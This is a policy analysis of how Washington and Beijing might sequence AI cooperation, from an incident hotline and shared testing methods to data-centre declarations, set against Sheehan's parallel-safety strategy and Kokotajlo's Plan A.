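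The cryptography findings would be hard to classify even with a good definition of an incident. Banks and governments in both countries depend on encryption, so a weakness in it endangers both. But spies could also use that weakness, and a detailed warning to China would reveal how to attack. The channel's rules should settle in advance whether such a discovery counts as an incident. A government could tell its rival which systems to replace without explaining the flaw, though even that would help the rival's experts find it. Kimmel's poll is somewhat encouraging about related work, the use of new models to close holes in open-source software. This was one of only two topics to which the former officials gave better than even odds, the other being nuclear risk. Brundage and Werner also wanted Washington to pay for such repairs. Anyone can use a published repair, so the two governments would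 not have to exchange secret methods.

In October, Senator Cantwell proposed a secure line to Beijing modelled on the one to Moscow, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). The hotline is part of a six-point plan that also includes mandatory safety standards and independent audits, which Trump opposes. She would do well to have a separate hotline bill ready, as negotiators in 1963 separated the Moscow hotline from general disarmament. Another candidate for agreement is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which Dario Amodei included in his request to the Security Council and presented as a small first agreement that every country could accept.

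Opponents also have drafts ready. Hawley's bill would outlaw AI research with Chinese organisations, and Wolf's clause on NASA shows that a ban can be written in very few words. If Americans blamed China for the next serious incident, it would create an opening for bans like these rather than for agreement.

### Agreements made in a hurry

Critics object that governments soon reverse what they agree to in a panic. Frightened legislators vote for texts they have hardly read, and opponents keep quiet without changing their minds. Once the fear fades, the burdens of the agreement remain and its opponents speak up. There is also something improper about waiting for a disaster in order to pass measures that voters would normally reject. Anyone known to be waiting for one will find it harder to win trust afterwards.

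The 2013 agreement on Syria's chemical weapons supports part of this criticism. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and President Obama asked Congress to authorise air strikes, a vote he seemed likely to lose. American and Russian negotiators then agreed on a plan to remove Syria's stock after three days of talks in Geneva. By the following summer, ships had carried away about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But Syria had not declared everything, and in April 2017 its forces used sarin again. Syria might have lied in a longer negotiation too, but the deadlines left inspectors little time to check its list before the removal began.

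The agreements of 1963 and 1986 are still in force. Governments signed them quickly but had worked on their contents for years, so they are poor examples of rushed agreements. The 1964 Republican platform complained that the Democrats had opened a hotline "with a sworn enemy rather than with a proven friend." The Republican candidate lost that election badly, and no later president of either party closed the line.

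Those agreements also lasted because they demanded little. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after the test ban, which still allowed them underground. With less fallout in the air, the public lost interest, and governments didn't agree on the text of a complete ban until 1996. The Senate later rejected it. An incident channel for AI might similarly calm people enough to end the chance of a stronger agreement. That is a drawback for those who want binding limits, but it makes the channel more appealing to those who don't.

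The next chance to build on the channel comes in mid-December, days after the cryptography announcement, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne. The problem has attention, but political conditions are less favourable than in September. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington as strains on the relationship. The presidents could still publish a definition of an incident if their officials have one ready, since this requires no vote in Congress and no concession on chips.

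## Putting the tactics in order

Publishing a definition of an incident is a sensible first step because it needs no vote and concedes nothing. The order of the remaining tactics is harder to decide. Tactics that work well alone can undermine each other, so an administration that tried them all at once would probably do worse than one that took them in order.

### Tactics that work against each other

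Inspections are hard to reconcile with a safety-only framing. If an administration has told Congress that nothing of value will reach China, it can hardly admit Chinese inspectors to a data centre, where they would see how many chips a company has and how it protects them. Chinese researchers have also argued that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it. In June 2026, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, pointed out that Washington can easily take this argument as pressure to share sensitive American technology.

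In a crisis, a president could settle new measures with Beijing by executive agreement faster than Congress could approve them, but no senator would then have voted for them or have any reason to defend them later. Congress could reduce this problem by passing a law beforehand that allows the president to share certain warnings and technical help for, say, 180 days after a serious incident, and requires a vote to continue. Legislators rarely make time for such laws when nothing is wrong, though they might accept one as a clause in an incident reporting bill.

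Easy withdrawal reassures opponents in Washington but gives China less reason to invest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese ministry would have to spend 10 on staff and equipment for joint work that returns 4 a year for four years. If the work is certain to continue, the ministry gets back 16. If there is a 40 percent chance each year that Washington withdraws before that year's return arrives, the ministry can expect only about 5, less than it would spend. It breaks even when the risk is about 18 percent a year. Friedman would include a withdrawal period in any credible agreement, which would lower that risk. But a long notice period weakens the promise to stop as soon as China cheats. A compromise would allow immediate suspension for a short list of violations and require notice for any other reason.

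Quiet talks between specialists escape attack as long as nobody notices them. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since October 2019, according to CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs them on the Chinese side. In China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Yaqi Li attributes their survival partly to funding from private foundations, which meant that neither government could end them by cutting the budget. But Li also finds that such work rarely reaches policymakers. For example, the two institutions wrote a joint glossary of AI terms, but there is no procedure for adopting its definitions in American standards. This limited influence may be part of the reason the talks escaped attack.

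Official talks are harder to keep quiet, and once they become public, critics can attack the secrecy as well as the content. Roytburg described the private discussion of guardrails on the day Xi visited the White House. The officials involved could not count on Trump to defend them, either. Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen.

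Li suggests that Washington regard unofficial talks as "intelligence, not concession" because they show how Chinese thinking is changing. That argument might work in Congress, but Chinese participants who heard it might stop coming. The Cox Committee accused Chinese scientists of using the laboratory exchanges to gather intelligence, which helped end the exchanges. Confidential briefings for committee leaders seem a safer way to protect the talks, since members who have known about them for a year would find it awkward to claim surprise.

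### What thirteen experts would discuss first

The first subject matters because opponents will judge the rest of the agreement by it. Kimmel's poll of seven former US officials and six specialists in AI safety or unofficial talks can help guide the choice. They rated each of the twelve subjects from 1 to 5 for value and for feasibility, meaning the chance that the two governments could make meaningful progress despite the many ways their talks can fail.

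Both groups broadly agreed that the subjects were valuable, but the specialists were more hopeful about nearly all of them. The four subjects with the best combined ratings were weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity, non-state actors and nuclear risk. Of these, the former officials gave only nuclear risk better than even odds.

The history of nuclear talks is also mildly encouraging. China suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan, but Xi and Biden reached their understanding on human control of nuclear weapons four months later.

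The ranking is fragile, however. If one of the seven officials had given a 1 instead of a 5, the group's average would have fallen by more than half a point. Neither group represents its field, since Kimmel found them through contacts and referrals. The officials may be gloomier because they have watched negotiations fail, or the specialists may be more hopeful because optimists are drawn to such work, and thirteen answers are too few to tell which. The poll also asked about progress with China, so a subject the respondents rated highly could still fail in a House committee.

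Kimmel recommends a working group on one or two subjects that starts with information exchanges requiring little of either side and moves on to closer cooperation. Kimmel also wants Washington to invite public comments first, as it did for the US-China Board of Trade after the May summit. Inviting comments would mean giving up secrecy, but critics who ignored the invitation would have weaker grounds to complain later.

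### Expertise in one office, authority in another

Whatever the subject, someone has to decide how much to tell the other side. Asia Society's Center for China Analysis finds that in both governments, authority and the expertise to evaluate frontier models mostly belong to different people.

On the American side, most of the expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests companies' models. CAISI cannot stop a release, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. Bessent has the president's authority to lead the talks with China, but he has a small staff, and the Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI.

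China's foreign ministry represents the country in international AI talks but can't direct the security services, the armed forces or the ministries that run AI policy. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is a network of research institutes that does not test models itself, although several of its members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, which would make it an awkward partner.

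The Center also blames this gap for the end of the 2024 dialogue in Geneva, which it thinks generalists ran without enough technical knowledge. According to a May 2026 Carnegie Endowment commentary, however, the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Better staffing might not have saved the dialogue, since Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI within hours of taking office.

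The gap is still a political weakness. An official who exchanged testing methods without expert advice could repeat the mistake of the Commerce Department officer who cleared Hughes's rocket analysis alone in 1995. An administration could give CAISI and the nuclear weapons laboratories a veto over anything technical that goes to China. The laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear dangers in a top-secret setting since April 2024, so they have the knowledge and security clearances needed.

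### A package in five stages

The package below is an illustration of how the tactics could fit together. No government has proposed it, and its time limits are guesses.

| Stage | Likely attack | Safeguard | Evidence needed to move on | Trigger for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree what counts as an incident | China will ignore the line whenever it is angry | A published list of events and daily test messages | Six months of answered tests and one joint exercise | A week of unanswered tests, or a knowingly false warning |
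| 2. Exchange testing methods | Americans will teach China to bring out dangerous skills | Broad methods only; specialists clear every document and keep a copy for Congress | Each side can answer detailed questions about its own tests | Repeated pressure for secret test questions or model access |
| 3. Start joint verification research | Chinese engineers will learn to fool the monitors | Older chips, no frontier models, published results | Monitors catch nearly all disguised work and raise few false alarms | Tampering, or refusal to publish a bad result |
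| 4. Declare large data centres | China will get a list of targets and hide its own sites | Only sites that satellites can already find; simultaneous exchange | For a year, the lists match what intelligence agencies know | A large undeclared site without an explanation within 30 days |
| 5. Consider transferring capability | Washington is arming a rival | A separate vote in Congress; rented access before anything permanent | Specialists judge that the safety gain clearly outweighs the help to China | Misuse, or a breach of any earlier stage |

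The first stage addresses a weakness in existing crisis lines. The Defense Telephone Link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, and China has left urgent calls unanswered in several crises. A single missed test might be a technical fault, but a week without a response would almost certainly be deliberate. In that case Washington should halt the later stages but leave the line connected, because a crisis line is most useful when relations are worst.

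Hacking would be a bad first subject for the second stage. An executive order of June 2026 set up a process for judging how well models can hack, but the threshold for closer government review is secret, so American officials could not tell their Chinese counterparts what result worries them. Biological and chemical dangers look more promising. They scored well in Kimmel's poll, and Asia Society's Center also thinks weapons of mass destruction may be the easiest early subject for technical exchange. The specialists who clear documents would still have to keep the test questions secret. They should expect Chinese scientists to ask for access to models, and shouldn't treat a single request as evidence of bad faith.

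Joint verification research is easier to defend to people who distrust China, since they most want to catch it cheating. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists such research alongside extending the American lead over China. The research would still teach Chinese engineers something about American monitors, and the administration should tell Congress this before a critic does.

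Declaring data centres is the first stage that would probably need a law, because companies own the sites and might refuse to report them. If the threshold for declaring a site is about 10 megawatts, Chinese satellites can already find most of the American ones, so the list would add little for anyone planning an attack. The owners' names and the number of chips in each building would add more, but a first version could leave them out. China would reveal how far behind it is in computing power, which is more sensitive, so it might stop after the third stage. If it did, the United States would still have a working incident line, some knowledge of Chinese testing and better monitors.

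That possibility suggests that each stage should be worth having even if the next never comes. An administration should also avoid promising the fifth stage. Opponents would cite the promise to argue against the incident line, and if the first stage's declared purpose was to prepare for sharing capability, officials could no longer say it was only about safety. The drawback is that China would have less to look forward to. Its diplomats have wanted export controls lifted since Geneva, and Bessent's September proposal, as Stanciuc reported, left chip controls out. This package would also exclude them until the fifth stage at the earliest, and perhaps permanently.

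The timing is awkward too. If the first stage ran from January to June 2027 and the next two took a year each, the data-centre stage would begin in mid-2029, under a new president. Running the second and third stages at the same time would bring it forward to mid-2028, during a presidential campaign. People who expect AI to become dangerous before then will find the package far too slow.

### Parallel action or an early comprehensive deal

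Two alternative strategies would avoid most of this sequence. Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" needs no binding terms, and Plan A would settle nearly everything in one verified agreement.

Sheehan expects the most important decisions to come from inside each country and to follow "national (and political) self-interest." His strategy therefore requires almost no Senate action on foreign policy, and a hostile president could end the talks without undoing safety work at home. But it relies on Americans wanting that work for their own reasons. So far Washington has required less of its companies than Beijing has. The June executive order only encourages companies to give the government up to 30 days of access before a release. If this continues, the American half of the parallel effort will depend largely on companies' choices.

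Plan A makes much bolder assumptions about domestic politics. Kokotajlo described its scenario in an August interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. In the scenario, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, and AI then dominates the 2028 presidential election. The candidates debate five strategies, from racing ahead to shutting AI development down, and the winner carries out the one they argued for. He was not confident this would happen, but he expected AI companies to be so large by 2028 that voters could hardly ignore them.

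Winning an election on AI would not give a president control of the companies. According to Friedman, the president would still face private owners of laboratories and data centres, courts that would hear their property claims, and states with influence over energy and construction. Friedman thinks Plan A assumes that the United States suddenly gains China's power to command industry and that China gains American openness. Domestic politics could also block the plan in other countries. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes a critic who cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada, especially if Canada was chosen because it would be easy to attack. Zvi considers this a minor problem if the money is good enough.

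Even if a president obtained the agreement, domestic opposition would continue. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for having no real procedures for making decisions. Under the plan, the two countries would repeatedly raise a shared ceiling on what AI may do. Each increase would give opponents in Washington another chance to argue that China was gaining too much, or that the ceiling should not exist.

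Plan A would also need far more staff than either government has assigned. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, much as American and Soviet staffs were during the Second World War. The comparison partly holds because those governments distrusted each other and the Soviets were spying on the American bomb project. But they had a common enemy that was already killing their people, and they stopped cooperating soon after defeating it.

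Defenders of Plan A reply that what is politically possible can change quickly. Astral Codex Ten cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15 to 18 percent after the Hugging Face attack, and lowered his estimate for an unrestrained race from 30 to 20 percent. These are one forecaster's guesses, and Congress has since responded more weakly than they might suggest.

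The two strategies rest on different beliefs about how soon superintelligence will arrive. Zvi, who wants people to take Plan A seriously, concedes that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose the plan. That would seriously hurt its chances in the Senate, where it would need votes from many people who think the danger is distant or imaginary. A senator can support an incident line, or Sheehan's exchange of testing practices, without holding any view on superintelligence. But if the danger is only a few years away, measures like these may do little to prevent it.

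The strategies have moved closer together since July, because Kokotajlo now prefers to start with domestic rules, much as Sheehan does. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that domestic rules might be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely, though China hawks say the United States cannot restrain its own companies until China does the same. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whom Zvi quotes in support of Plan A, thinks even partial versions of the plan would be useful.

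Supporters of both strategies could therefore back the first three stages of the package. They would disagree about the fourth, because Sheehan treats binding terms as a bonus, while Plan A cannot work unless both countries declare nearly all their chips. By the fourth stage, officials would know whether China answers the line and whether the monitors work. But Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and on that schedule officials might learn this too late to act on it.
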